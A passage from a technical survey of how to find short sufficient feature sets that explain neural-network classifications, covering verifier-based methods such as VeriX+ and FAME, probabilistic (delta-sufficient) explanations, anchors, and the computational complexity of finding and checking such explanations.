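Tracking the lowest and highest value of each unit is fast, but the ranges can be wider than necessary. If a network computes x − x for an x between 0 and 1, the method treats the two terms as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1, although the result is always 0. The verifier can get tighter ranges by splitting the problem into two cases, one with a hidden unit switched on and one with it off. But m undecided units can lead to up to 2^m cases, so verifiers usually stop after a time limit. When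 that happens, the search keeps the feature it was testing, so the explanation is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

Even without time limits, this search finds a minimal set, but not necessarily a smallest one. Finding a smallest set is much harder because the number of minimal sets can grow exponentially with the number of input features.

### Making the search faster

Checking features one at a time is slow, but freeing several at once can break the guarantee. In the threshold network on input 1111, for example, we can free x1 or x2, but not both. A method that frees a batch of features must therefore check them together.

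*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriX+, a system that tries to free half of the features at once and splits that half into smaller batches if the check fails. On one network for handwritten digits, this and a better order for the verifier's checks cut the average time from 439 to 46 seconds. VeriX+ also estimates how far each feature alone could lower the predicted label's score, and starts with the features that could lower it least. On one network for traffic signs, this order shortened the average explanation from 569 pixels to 356.

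Another approach, from *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025), is to shrink the network by merging hidden units that behave alike. The merged network gives a range of outputs that contains the original network's output, so a set of features that is sufficient for the merged network is also sufficient for the original. The method starts with 10% of the original number of units. If it fails to show that a set is sufficient, it splits some of the merged units and tries again. This reduced computation time by 36% to 56% on three sets of images.

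*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit on how much freeing each feature could help a rival label. If the limits for a batch of features add up to less than the predicted label's guaranteed lead, the method can free the whole batch at once. It then recalculates the limits and repeats. Afterwards, VeriX+ can remove features from the explanation that the estimates were too crude to free.

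### Sizes and times for image classifiers

Researchers usually test these methods on three collections of small images. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 in all. GTSRB contains traffic signs and CIFAR-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of object, both with 32 × 32 pixels, or 1,024. Brightness runs from 0 to 1. The table gives average sizes:

| Source | Images and network | Radius | Pixels held | Time per image |
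|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | MNIST, 20 hidden units | 0.05 | 180 | 28 s |
| Wu and colleagues | GTSRB, small convolutional | 0.01 | 356 | 251 s |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 0.01 | 554 | 371 s |
| Bassan, Elboher and colleagues | MNIST, seven layers of 200 units | 0.01 | 204 | limit of 100 s |
| Bassan, Elboher and colleagues | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.001 | 308 | limit of 1,000 s |
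| Bassan, Elboher and colleagues | GTSRB, convolutional | 0.01 | 231 | limit of 10,000 s |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | MNIST, 20 hidden units | 0.05 | 224 | 14 s |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | GTSRB, small convolutional | 0.01 | 322 | 138 s |

The explanations include about a quarter to a half of each image. Shorter ones may exist, since the searches don't look for the smallest sets.

The rows don't compare the methods fairly. Boumazouza and colleagues also ran VeriX+ alone, on the same digit network and with the same stated radius as in the original VeriX+ experiment, and got an average of 280 pixels instead of 180. In their own comparison, FAME followed by VeriX+ gave smaller sets than VeriX+ alone on three of four networks. On the fourth, a simple traffic-sign network, the combination gave larger sets (333 features against 313) but was six times as fast.

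These networks are tiny by current standards. Boumazouza and colleagues found that VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on a somewhat deeper CIFAR-10 network. One version of FAME took about 32 minutes per image and freed 476 of the 1,024 pixels on average, while the full procedure freed 241. The explanations therefore kept roughly half to three quarters of the image. Wu and colleagues say that VeriX+ does not yet scale to large language models.

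The largest network in this group has about 230,000 hidden units. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) report in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that the standard search on this network took more than seven hours per CIFAR-10 image. For one handwritten digit, the search returned a set of pixels covering so much of the image that they call it "too large to be meaningful".

Part of the problem is that the standard search treats a pixel the same way whether the verifier found a change that flips the label or ran out of time. De Palma and colleagues record the two cases separately and let the undecided pixels vary during later checks, which makes flips easier to find. On a smaller digit network with about 25,000 hidden units, the standard search took 45 minutes per image, held 248 pixels on average and found no flips. The new search took 10 minutes, held 255 pixels and found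 a flip for 160 of them. For the digit with the oversized explanation, the pixels with a known flip were few and pointed to a recognisable change in its shape.

### What the radius does to the guarantee

A set that is sufficient for a large radius is also sufficient for a smaller one, so the smallest sufficient set can only grow or stay the same size as the radius increases. On MNIST, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues found that the average explanation had 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007, 153 at 0.010 and 219 at 0.012. An appendix to *FAME* describes explanation size as inversely related to the radius, but the reason it gives, that larger radii lead to looser bounds, would make explanations longer.

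The tested radii are also very small. A typical image file has 255 steps between black and white, and a radius of 0.01 lets a pixel move by less than three of them. A claim that 204 pixels guarantee the label "7" therefore means that the label will stay the same if those pixels keep their values and the rest of the image changes too little for anyone to notice. The guarantee doesn't cover erasing the rest of the image. A guarantee against any change to the other pixels, however large, like the one we required for the toy networks, would need at least as many fixed pixels and probably far more.

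At the other extreme, the shortest sufficient set is empty when no change within the radius can alter the label, because no pixel has to be held fixed. Wu and colleagues leave such images out of their averages. Among correctly classified digits, these images made up 4% for an ordinary network and 52% for one trained to resist hostile changes. The empty explanation is perfectly faithful, but it shows only that the label is stable, not why the network assigned it.

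A non-empty set can be informative. In one VeriX+ example, a network recognises a "2", and turning some of the held pixels near the centre from black to white can change its answer to "8". People can understand this because it matches the difference between the two shapes.

VeriX+ also works on text, where the features are tokens and the radius limits how far the numbers representing each token can move. It was tested on a small language model that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. For one review that mentioned "one of the more intelligent children's movies", holding "intelligent" and "movies" fixed was enough to guarantee the model's output. In reviews of more than 500 tokens, the average explanation had 15 tokens. Wu and colleagues excluded every review whose explanation had 50 tokens or more, so this average covers only the shorter explanations and may exaggerate how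 much better the results are than those for images.

### Guarantees that relate features to each other

A list of features can only fix each value separately. In Kolárik and colleagues' example, the explanation is "x1 is 1 and x3 is 3". But the network outputs class A whenever x1 + x3 is at least 4, because h2 is then 0 whatever x2 is. This condition is just as short, covers many more inputs, and shows that a larger x1 can make up for a smaller x3.

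Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) call such a statement a space explanation in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*. It can be any logical formula φ, as long as the network gives every input that satisfies φ the same class as the original input. To find one, they use a solver to prove that the original input cannot get another class. They then use Craig interpolation to extract from the proof a weaker condition that still rules out the other classes. This takes one call to the solver, whereas the search for a sufficient set takes one per feature.

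One test of the method used a network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 medical measurements. A minimal sufficient set fixed about eight of them. A space explanation allowed all 13 to vary and could express, for example, how age and cholesterol jointly affect the prediction, but on average it consisted of 51 equations and inequalities. Removing every unnecessary one left about four and raised the computation time from 0.04 to 17 seconds.

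Even about four inequalities may be a lot to read, since each can be a weighted sum of several measurements. For a digit network with 200 hidden units, the formulas had 209 terms with most settings and more than 67,000 with one setting, and attempts to shorten them exceeded the two-hour limit. Allowing inequalities does make some outputs much easier to explain. Explaining a majority vote takes a list of 51 inputs but only one inequality, "the inputs add up to at least 51". However, a proof does not necessarily produce the formula a person would have chosen.

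### Confidence in meaningless pixels

Even a very small set of pixels may mean nothing to a person. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest groups of pixels that kept image classifiers confident. They replaced pixels one at a time with the average value over all images, always choosing the pixel whose replacement lowered confidence least. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers remained at least 99% confident with fewer than 5% of the pixels on average, or about 50 out of 1,024.

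These pixels looked like scattered dots to people. Four participants who saw only 5% of each image's pixels classified 19% of the images correctly, compared with 10% expected from guessing. A standard network classified 92.5% of the same kind of image correctly, matching its accuracy on complete images. When the 5% of pixels were chosen at random, the network did no better than guessing.

The results for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, were similar. A classifier needed about 9% of the pixels to be 90% confident, and those pixels were often not on the object. They traced the plate and the table for a pizza, included bamboo for a giant panda, and lay in the sky for a traffic light.

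Carter and colleagues argue that such pixels contain real statistical patterns, because new networks trained on only the selected 5% of each image were almost as accurate on the selected pixels of new images. This is not quite conclusive, because the network that selected the pixels had seen the whole image, so the pixels' positions may have revealed the label. But the finding that the original classifiers were confident doesn't depend on this experiment.

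Carter and colleagues' sets are sufficient only in a weak sense, because they keep the output when the other pixels take one particular value. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues used the same method to select sets for their own networks, then checked the sets with a verifier. Only 22% of the sets for MNIST and 6% for GTSRB were sufficient within a radius of 0.01, and none for CIFAR-10 were sufficient within 0.001. A set can therefore keep the output when all the other pixels turn grey but not when they change very slightly.

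A verified set can also look sensible when the network uses the background, because the guarantee only holds while the rest of the image stays almost the same. In a test on traffic signs, 93% of the pixels in the verified sets lay within the marked area of the sign, but the networks may still have used the background, since the test barely let it change.

Whether a small set suggests a correct answer or a mistake also depends on which kind of set is used. On digits that an ordinary network misclassified, Wu and colleagues had to hold an average of 399 pixels fixed, compared with 177 for correctly classified digits. One likely reason is that many mistakes lie close to the boundary between two labels, where small changes to many different pixels can flip the output. Carter and colleagues, by contrast, found smaller sets for mistakes than for correct answers.

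Researchers disagree about whether shorter explanations are better. Boumazouza and colleagues consider a smaller set of input features strictly better as long as it is sufficient, while Wu and colleagues note that there is no consensus on size as a measure of quality. In Carter and colleagues' experiment, people classified images more accurately the more pixels they saw. An engineer can still learn from 50 meaningless pixels that a classifier doesn't need to see an object to recognise it, but someone who wants to know why the network answered "ship" learns only the pixels' positions and colours.

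## Input features that make the output very likely

A guaranteed set has to keep the output for every value of the free features, including very unusual combinations. Accepting a few exceptions can make the list much shorter. A set S of features is δ-sufficient for the output on x if

Pr[f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S] ≥ δ

where z is a random input. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, studied such sets for features that are equally likely to be 0 or 1. Setting δ = 1 gives the sufficient sets of the previous section.

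*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) gives the invented example of a bank customer whose loan a model approves. Six conditions are needed to guarantee the approval, including account age, citizenship and years in work. But the model approves 98% of all applicants who meet two of them, an income of at least 65,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of at most 30%. The shorter list is easier to use, since people can keep only about seven items in short-term memory and reason about only four or five that interact.

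A high probability is also easier to check than a guarantee. We can draw random values for the free features, run the network and count how often the output stays the same. About 26,500 runs are enough to estimate the probability to within one percentage point, with a 1% risk of a larger error. This follows from an inequality that *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) uses for the same purpose. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of features, unlike in a brute-force check of a guarantee.

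### How much length the relaxation saves

Take the majority vote over 101 inputs, all of them 1, where certainty needs 51 fixed inputs. Suppose we fix only 20. The other 81 then have to supply at least 31 more ones. If each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the number of ones among them has a mean of 40.5 and a standard deviation of √81/2 = 4.5. The normal approximation, with 30.5 as the cut-off for "at least 31", gives

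Pr(output stays 1) ≈ Φ((40.5 − 30.5)/4.5) = Φ(2.22) ≈ 0.987

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. So 20 inputs make the output about 98.7% likely.

With m votes fixed, the argument of Φ is m/√(101 − m), so the m required for a given probability grows roughly as the square root of the number of voters. With 1,000,001 voters, guaranteeing the output requires fixing 500,001 votes, but fixing about 2,220 makes it 98.7% likely.

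The explanation can shrink even more when one feature dominates. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a model with 1,000 inputs that outputs 1 when 1000·x1 + x2 + … + x1000 is at least 1,250. When all inputs are 1, every sufficient set has at least 251 features, but fixing x1 alone keeps the output at 1 with a probability above 0.999999.

Even with this relaxation, an explanation of parity must list every input whenever δ is above 1/2. If one input is left free, exactly half of the possible completions have an odd number of ones, so both outputs are equally likely.

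Requiring the features to make the output 90% likely instead of certain shortens the explanation very little for the function of 100 inputs whose outputs we chose by coin flips. The same counting argument as before shows that we can leave out five features instead of four. The expected number of ways to leave out six is about 0.01.

The required probability, δ, can also greatly affect the length of the shortest explanation. In the threshold network on 1111, fixing x1 alone gives the output a probability of 7/8, so one feature is enough at δ = 0.87 but not at δ = 0.88. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that for models that compare a weighted sum of d inputs with a threshold, a tiny increase in δ can multiply the length of the shortest explanation by almost √d.

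### A theorem about most inputs

We could calculate these lengths because we knew the functions. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, prove a result for functions that we can run but not look inside. It depends on the function's average certificate complexity,

C(f) = average of C(f, x) over all inputs x

where C(f, x) is the size of the smallest sufficient set for x. For the threshold network, C(f) is 2.125, because 14 of the 16 inputs have a sufficient set of two features and the other two, 0111 and 1000, need three. For parity it is the number of inputs.

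The average size of the smallest sufficient set can be far below the maximum. Consider a function that outputs 1 only if all n inputs are 1. The input with all ones has no sufficient set smaller than n, but on every other input a single 0 is enough to guarantee the output. *On (Simple) Decision Tree Rank* (2022) gives the average as 1 + (n − 1)/2^n, which is barely more than 1 when n is large.

The algorithm requires us to choose ε = 1 − δ, the tolerated probability that the output changes, and γ, the share of inputs on which the algorithm may fail. It returns a δ-sufficient set for at least a 1 − γ share of all possible inputs, and the size of this set is at most polynomial in C(f), 1/ε and 1/γ. The running time and the number of times the algorithm evaluates f are polynomial in these quantities and in the number of features d.

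The bound on the size does not contain d, so a function of a million features gets the same bound as a function of a hundred if C(f) is the same for both. Finding the smallest δ-sufficient set for a given input is infeasible in general, and *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that even approximating its size is hard for decision trees. The theorem avoids this obstacle by allowing failures on some inputs and by comparing the set's size with an average over all inputs, not with the size of the smallest set for the given input.

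### From short lists to a shallow decision tree

The proof uses decision trees. A decision tree tests one feature, uses the result to choose the next feature to test, and continues until it reaches an output. The features it tests on an input are a sufficient set for its output on that input, so a shallow tree has short explanations for all inputs.

The converse is less obvious. Different inputs may have short sufficient sets with different members, while a tree has to start by testing the same feature on all of them. If every input has a sufficient set of at most k features, however, we can build a tree of depth at most k²:

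1. Take a sufficient set for some input with output 1, and test all its features.
2. Every sufficient set for an output of 0 shares a feature with this set. Otherwise, we could combine the values from both sets into one input, which would have to produce both outputs.
3. Each sufficient set for 0 therefore has at least one fewer untested feature than before.
4. Repeat with a set that fits the results so far. After at most k rounds, the sufficient sets for 0 have no untested features left, so the output is settled.

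This argument needs a limit on the largest set, and the function that requires all ones shows how misleading the largest can be. Gábor Tardos conjectured in 1989 that a similar relationship holds if the tree may make some mistakes, and Clifford Smyth proved it in 2002. Let D(f, ε) be the smallest depth of a tree that disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs. From Smyth's theorem, Blanc and colleagues derive

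D(f, ε) ≤ O(C(f)²/ε⁹)

where O hides a constant factor.

An accurate tree T yields explanations of f itself. Suppose T disagrees with f on at most a fraction εγ/2 of all inputs. Then at most a fraction γ/2 of inputs lie on paths where the disagreement rate exceeds ε, since otherwise the total disagreement would exceed εγ/2. For every other input on which T and f agree, fixing the features on its path keeps f's output with probability at least 1 − ε.

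At a depth of 50, the tree can have 2^50 endpoints (about 10^15), far too many to write down. But the tree is implicit, and the algorithm can calculate any part of it on request without building the rest. Explaining one input requires only the 50 features on its path. Since all explanations come from the same tree, we can also compare two inputs by how far their paths go before they split.

### How the algorithm chooses features

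The algorithm chooses features that make the output more stable under noise. To measure stability, we draw a random input z and make a noisy copy z′ by redrawing each feature with probability p. The noise sensitivity of f is

NS_p(f) = Pr[f(z) ≠ f(z′)]

A feature's score is the amount by which fixing it lowers the noise sensitivity, averaged over its two possible values. The algorithm then explains x as follows:

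1. Start with an empty set S.
2. Fix the features in S at their values in x, and estimate the score of every other feature by sampling.
3. Add the feature with the highest score to S.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until S reaches a preset size.
5. Draw random values for the free features to check that S is δ-sufficient. If it is not, report a failure.

A feature's influence is the probability that flipping it alone changes the output on a random input. When the noise is low, the feature's score is approximately p/2 times its influence. In the threshold network, x1 has an influence of 3/4 and each other input has 1/4, so the algorithm starts with x1. For the input 1111, this fixes x1 at 1, and the output can then be 0 only if the other three inputs are all 0. Those three have equal scores, so the algorithm can add x2 next, and x1 and x2 together guarantee the output.

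A mathematical result from 2026 helps explain why a useful feature is likely to be available. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, present a proof about quantum computing that David Turturean found using an AI research system. One step shows that any function with two possible outputs satisfies

largest influence ≥ 4 · A₁ · A₀

To calculate A₁, we assign each input with output 1 the value 1/|S|, where S is a sufficient set for that input, assign 0 to all other inputs, and average over all inputs. We calculate A₀ the same way for output 0. For the threshold network, the inequality guarantees a feature with an influence of at least 0.23, and x1 has an influence of 0.75. The inequality also implies that a function with mostly short sufficient sets for both outputs has an influential feature, unless one output is very rare. This result alone doesn't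 limit the length of a particular explanation.

### What the theorem assumes

The 2021 theorem applies to features with two values. A grey pixel with 256 levels would need eight binary features, and a list of bits is harder to understand than a list of pixels. If the features are instead yes-or-no conditions, such as "income at least 50,000" and "income at least 65,000", drawing them independently can create applicants who meet the higher limit but not the lower one.

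The theorem also assumes that all inputs are equally likely. A random image of 784 black or white pixels looks like static, and all the digits people will ever write are a vanishingly small share of the 2^784 possible images. Even with γ at 1%, the algorithm could fail on every real digit without contradicting the theorem. In their 2022 follow-up, Blanc and colleagues call the assumption of uniform inputs a significant shortcoming. In the 2021 paper, they attribute it to the method for growing the tree, since the link between sufficient sets and shallow trees holds for any independent features.

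Most importantly, the result lets us find short explanations only where they exist, so it is useful only if C(f) is small. The theorem doesn't show this for any real network. The verified sets for image classifiers held a quarter to a half of the pixels fixed, even though they covered only tiny changes. Shorter sets may exist, but these findings give little reason to expect a small C(f).

A large C(f) does not rule out short δ-sufficient sets either. For the vote with 1,000,001 inputs, C(f) is 500,001, but fixing about 2,220 votes makes the result 98.7% likely. The follow-up's informal version of the theorem uses the average size of approximate sets, but the 2021 proof uses exact sets.

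The algorithm's bound on the length of the list is enormous. If C(f) is 2 and both ε and γ are 0.1, the tree in the proof may disagree with f on about 1% of inputs. The formula for D then gives 4 × 10^18, before the constant factor, and the bound involves the cube of this number. Any real input has far fewer features than that. The theorem shows that the length need not grow with the number of features, but not that the algorithm's explanations are short enough to read.

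### Why adding a feature can lower the probability

Adding a feature to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, but a δ-sufficient set can stop being δ-sufficient if the added feature's value counts against the output. For example, the threshold network outputs 1 on 0111. With nothing fixed, a random input gives this output half the time. If we fix x1 at 0, the probability falls to 1/8, because the other three features must then all be 1.

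Blanc and colleagues' algorithm still starts with x1 on this input, because the score averages over both values of x1. It ends up listing all four features, while the smallest sufficient set is {x2, x3, x4}.

In another example, each feature value is harmless by itself, but the combination matters. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives a case equivalent to a function of three inputs that outputs 0 if exactly two of them are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. The input to explain is 111.

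| Features fixed at 1 | Probability that the output stays 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 5/8 |
| Any one | 1/2 |
| Any two | 1/2 |
| All three | 1 |

Suppose δ is 5/8. A search that starts with all three features and tries to remove one at a time will stop immediately, because removing any one of them lowers the probability to 1/2, even though the empty set is δ-sufficient. The one-pass search that finds minimal sufficient sets therefore doesn't always find minimal δ-sufficient ones.

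Bassan and colleagues prove that this problem disappears when we average the probability over all inputs, fixing the listed features at each input's own values. In the threshold network, fixing x1 lowers the probability on 0111 but raises the average over all 16 inputs from 50% to 78%. A list for inputs in general can therefore be easier to find than a list for one input.

Explaining a single input is also manageable for models that compare a weighted sum with a threshold. Subercaseaux and colleagues rank the features by how strongly their actual values support the output. When all inputs are equally likely, fixing the top features in this ranking makes the output at least as likely as fixing any other set of the same size. On the input 0111, x1 ranks last. The argument fails if some features are more likely than others to be 1, and Subercaseaux and colleagues leave that case open.

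### How the free features are drawn

Whether a set of features is δ-sufficient depends on the distribution of the free features as well as on the network. In the threshold network, the probability of 7/8 for x1 is correct if the other inputs are independent fair coin flips. If each of them is 1 with probability 10% instead, the probability falls to 27%. If each is 1 half the time but they are always equal to one another, it is 50%.

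The length of the explanation can change just as much. In the 101-person vote, making the output roughly 98.7% likely takes 20 fixed votes if the free votes are fair coin flips, about two if each free vote is 1 with probability 60%, and about 32 if that probability is 40%. At 60%, the shortest list is nearly empty because the output was already likely, so the list reflects the distribution more than how the network used this input.

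Koriche and colleagues use a distribution centred on the input being explained. Its probabilities are proportional to e^(−σh), where h is the number of features that differ from the original and σ controls how quickly the probability falls as h grows. At σ = 0, all inputs are equally likely. At σ = 2, each free feature keeps its original value about 88% of the time. With the distribution centred on 1111, the threshold network then outputs 1 with probability 96% even if we fix no features. A very local distribution, like a small radius, can therefore shorten an explanation until it contains no features.

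### Rate-distortion explanations

*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) applied the idea of likely outputs to image classifiers. It treats the explanation as a compressed version of the image. The kept pixels S retain their values, random values replace the rest to give an image y, and the distortion is

D(S) = ½ · E[(f(x) − f(y))²]

where f is the classifier's score for the label. The rate is the number of kept pixels, and the aim is to find the smallest set for a given distortion. If f can only be 0 or 1, the distortion is half the probability that the output changes, so a limit of (1 − δ)/2 is the same as requiring a δ-sufficient set.

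Since an exact search is infeasible, the method gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1 and mixes its original value with noise in that proportion. Gradient descent then lowers the distortion plus a penalty on the sum of the weights. To avoid sampling thousands of noisy images, the method treats the activations in each layer as normally distributed and tracks only their means and variances through the network. This produces an approximate ranking of pixels, with no guarantee that the list is the shortest possible.

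The researchers tested the method by starting with a random image and restoring the original pixels in the order the method ranked them. For handwritten digits, the classifier's score approached its original value faster than with the rankings from seven other methods. For colour photographs and a larger network, the method was best when few pixels were restored, but not at every later stage. These results are encouraging for short explanations, but the test measures nearly the same quantity that the method minimises, and the other methods had different aims.

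Unrealistic replacement values can distort these explanations too, according to *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021). *In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities* (2020) had already trained a second network to fill in the missing parts realistically. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) instead uses simple noise to keep the method understandable, although the resulting images are less realistic.

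The same paper also explains outputs by selecting wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. These coefficients describe patterns of brightness at different positions and scales, so one coefficient can describe a large smooth area that would take hundreds of pixels to list.

### Anchors

In 2018, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin proposed a widely used practical method that explains an output with a short rule, called an anchor, such as "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the model classifies it as positive". A rule's precision is the probability that the model gives the same output on random inputs that satisfy the rule. The method starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition that raises the estimated precision most, until the precision reaches a chosen threshold. An extended version keeps several candidate rules at each step.

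Koriche and colleagues point out that this process does not guarantee a short rule. It can always reach the threshold by adding conditions until the rule describes the entire input.

The 2021 paper by Blanc and colleagues gives an example where the rule can become very long. Suppose the output is the parity of two of the d features. Fixing both determines the output, but fixing only one leaves both outputs equally likely, just as fixing an irrelevant feature does. The method therefore can't distinguish the two relevant features from the rest, and may add all d − 2 others first. If it breaks ties at random, the rule will have about 35 conditions on average when d is 100. Using noise sensitivity avoids this problem, because flipping a feature changes the output exactly when that feature is relevant.

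Anchors work better on simpler models. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) found that they give meaningful results for text classifiers that add up a weight for each word. *A Sea of Words* (2022) proved a similar result for simple if-then rules, but also found that an anchor can omit a word that appears too often in the text. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive whenever it contains "excellent", and the sampling deletes each word outside the anchor with probability 1/2. If "excellent" appears five times, at least one copy survives in 31 of 32 samples on average. An empty anchor therefore has a precision of about 97%, which passes a 95% threshold, so the explanation would omit the only word the classifier uses.

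## Why short explanations are hard to find and check

None of the searches described so far is guaranteed to find the shortest list of features for an output of a real network. Complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, helps explain why. A short explanation can exist even if no one can find it, and if someone does find it, others may be unable to check it.

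Trying every set of features soon becomes impractical. An image of 784 pixels has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, and 2^784 sets of all sizes. Complexity theory counts an algorithm as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Here the input includes the network as well as the features. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm. To turn explanation into a yes-or-no problem, researchers ask whether there is a sufficient set of at most k features.

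### Easy to check but hard to find

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared three kinds of model whose inputs are 0s and 1s. The perceptron, a single unit that compares a weighted sum with a threshold, like our threshold network, is the easiest to explain. When the output is 1, we score each feature by its weight if its value is 1, and by minus its weight if its value is 0. We then keep the k features with the highest scores, set the others to the values that lower the sum most, and check whether the output is still 1. On 1111, x1 alone fails this test, but x1 and x2 together pass. If the top k features fail, every other set of k features fails too, so one test for each k is enough.

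In a decision tree, checking a list is still easy. We follow every branch that agrees with the listed values and check that they all end in the same output. But finding the smallest list is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that we can check in polynomial time, and here the proof is the list itself. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP, which few researchers expect.

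To prove that a problem is this hard, we show that a fast method for it would also solve a known NP-complete problem. Take the problem of placing cameras at junctions so that every street has a camera at one end or both, using as few cameras as possible. Mathematicians call it vertex cover. Suppose there are four junctions, with streets between 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 1 and 4, and 2 and 3. We build a network with one input per junction and one condition per street:

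output = (x1 or x2) and (x1 or x3) and (x1 or x4) and (x2 or x3)

The network outputs 1 on 1111. Fixing x1 and x2 at 1 makes every condition hold whatever the other inputs are, so {x1, x2} is sufficient. If we fix only x1, the last condition can fail, and fixing any other single input also leaves some street without a camera. In general, a set of inputs is sufficient exactly when cameras at those junctions cover every street. A fast method for finding the smallest sufficient set of any network would therefore solve the camera problem for any map. Building the network takes little time, because a few units can compute each "and" and "or". For example, max(0, a + b − 1) is the "and" of a and b.

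Barceló and colleagues give this kind of network an input of all zeros, for which it outputs 0, and ask how few inputs we have to switch to 1 to change the output. The answer is again the smallest number of cameras, so finding the smallest contrastive set of a multilayer network is NP-complete. Their proof for decision trees uses a longer construction based on a similar graph problem.

The difficulty is in finding the smallest set. The camera network is monotone, so the one-pass search finds a minimal set in four runs, but that set may be {x2, x3, x4} instead of the smaller {x1, x2}.

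### When checking is hard too

In a multilayer network, it can be hard even to check a given list. We can refute the list with one input that keeps the listed values and gets a different output, but to confirm it we have to rule out every such input, and no known kind of short proof always does this. Checking whether a list is sufficient is coNP-complete for multilayer networks, which means it is among the hardest problems in which every "no" answer has a quickly checkable proof.

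Searching for the smallest set adds a second difficulty. We must decide whether there is a list of a given size such that, for all values of the other features, the output stays the same. Questions of this "there is" then "for all" form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ, and finding the smallest sufficient set of a multilayer network is complete for this level. Even if a machine could instantly check any proposed list, the search would still be as hard as the one for cameras.

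Barceló and colleagues' results for the three kinds of model are:

| Task | Perceptron | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest contrastive set | P | P | NP-complete |
| Check a sufficient set | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient set | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the inputs that match a list and give output 1 | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

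The last task gives the exact probability of the output when all inputs are equally likely. Such counting problems make up the class #P. This task is harder for a perceptron than for a decision tree, although a perceptron's smallest sufficient set is easier to find. The added difficulty matters little in practice, because a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the count for a perceptron as closely as we like. Under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists for multilayer networks.

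*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) extends the results to networks with continuous inputs. A continuous region contains infinitely many inputs, but a proof can state which hidden units are on, which reduces the network to a linear formula. The paper also covers the common shortcut of fixing the values of all the free features, such as setting pixels to grey. Checking a list then takes one run of the network, but finding the shortest list is still NP-complete.

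### Lists that make the output likely

Checking whether a set is δ-sufficient means determining whether a large enough share of the possible inputs keep the output. PP is the class of problems where we must decide whether more than half of a set of possibilities pass a quick test. NP^PP contains the problems we could solve by guessing an answer and then checking it by solving PP problems. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a δ-sufficient set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete for every δ from 1/2 up to but not including 1.

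Their proof starts from a problem in which we try to choose the values of some inputs so that the output is 1 for most values of the others. In an explanation, we can only choose which existing values to keep. One step of the proof therefore makes two copies of each input whose value we choose, one set to 0 and the other to 1. Keeping a copy then amounts to choosing its value. Whenever the two copies disagree, an extra random input makes the outputs 0 and 1 equally likely, so these cases don't affect which output is in the majority.

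Part of this difficulty doesn't matter in practice. The exact probability is hard to compute, but we need it only when it is extremely close to δ. If we can tolerate errors in those cases, we can check an explanation by sampling.

Even then, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a list within a factor d^(1−α) of the shortest length unless P = NP, where d is the number of features and α is any number above 0. If at least one feature is necessary, the list of all d features is at most d times the shortest length, so the theorem rules out almost any guarantee better than listing every feature. For 784 pixels and α = 0.1, the factor is about 400, although the theorem concerns growth as d increases, not any particular image size. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* proves the same limit when the free features have fixed values, and a weaker limit, close to the square root of d, for sets that guarantee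 the output.

### Why one list for a whole dataset is easier

The problem becomes easier if we look for a single list of features that works well on average. Bassan and colleagues study v(S), the probability that the output stays the same when the features in S are fixed. They compare its value for one input with its average over many inputs.

The average v never falls when we add a feature, so a simple search reliably finds a minimal list. We start with all the features, repeatedly remove the one whose loss lowers v least, and stop when any further removal would take v below δ. The final list is minimal because if removing any single feature takes v below δ, removing several does too. If the inputs come from a dataset of examples, we can calculate v by running the network on them, so the search takes polynomial time for any network that is fast to run. By contrast, finding a minimal list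 for a single input is NP-hard for neural networks in the same setting. Arenas and colleagues had already shown that it is hard for decision trees when all inputs are equally likely.

To approximate the smallest list, rather than just find a minimal one, we need to know how the features' contributions combine. A function is supermodular if a feature's contribution never shrinks as the list grows. The average v is supermodular whenever the features are independent. For example, in the threshold network with all 16 inputs equally likely, fixing x2 first raises the average from 50% to about 53%, while fixing it last raises it from 87.5% to 100%.

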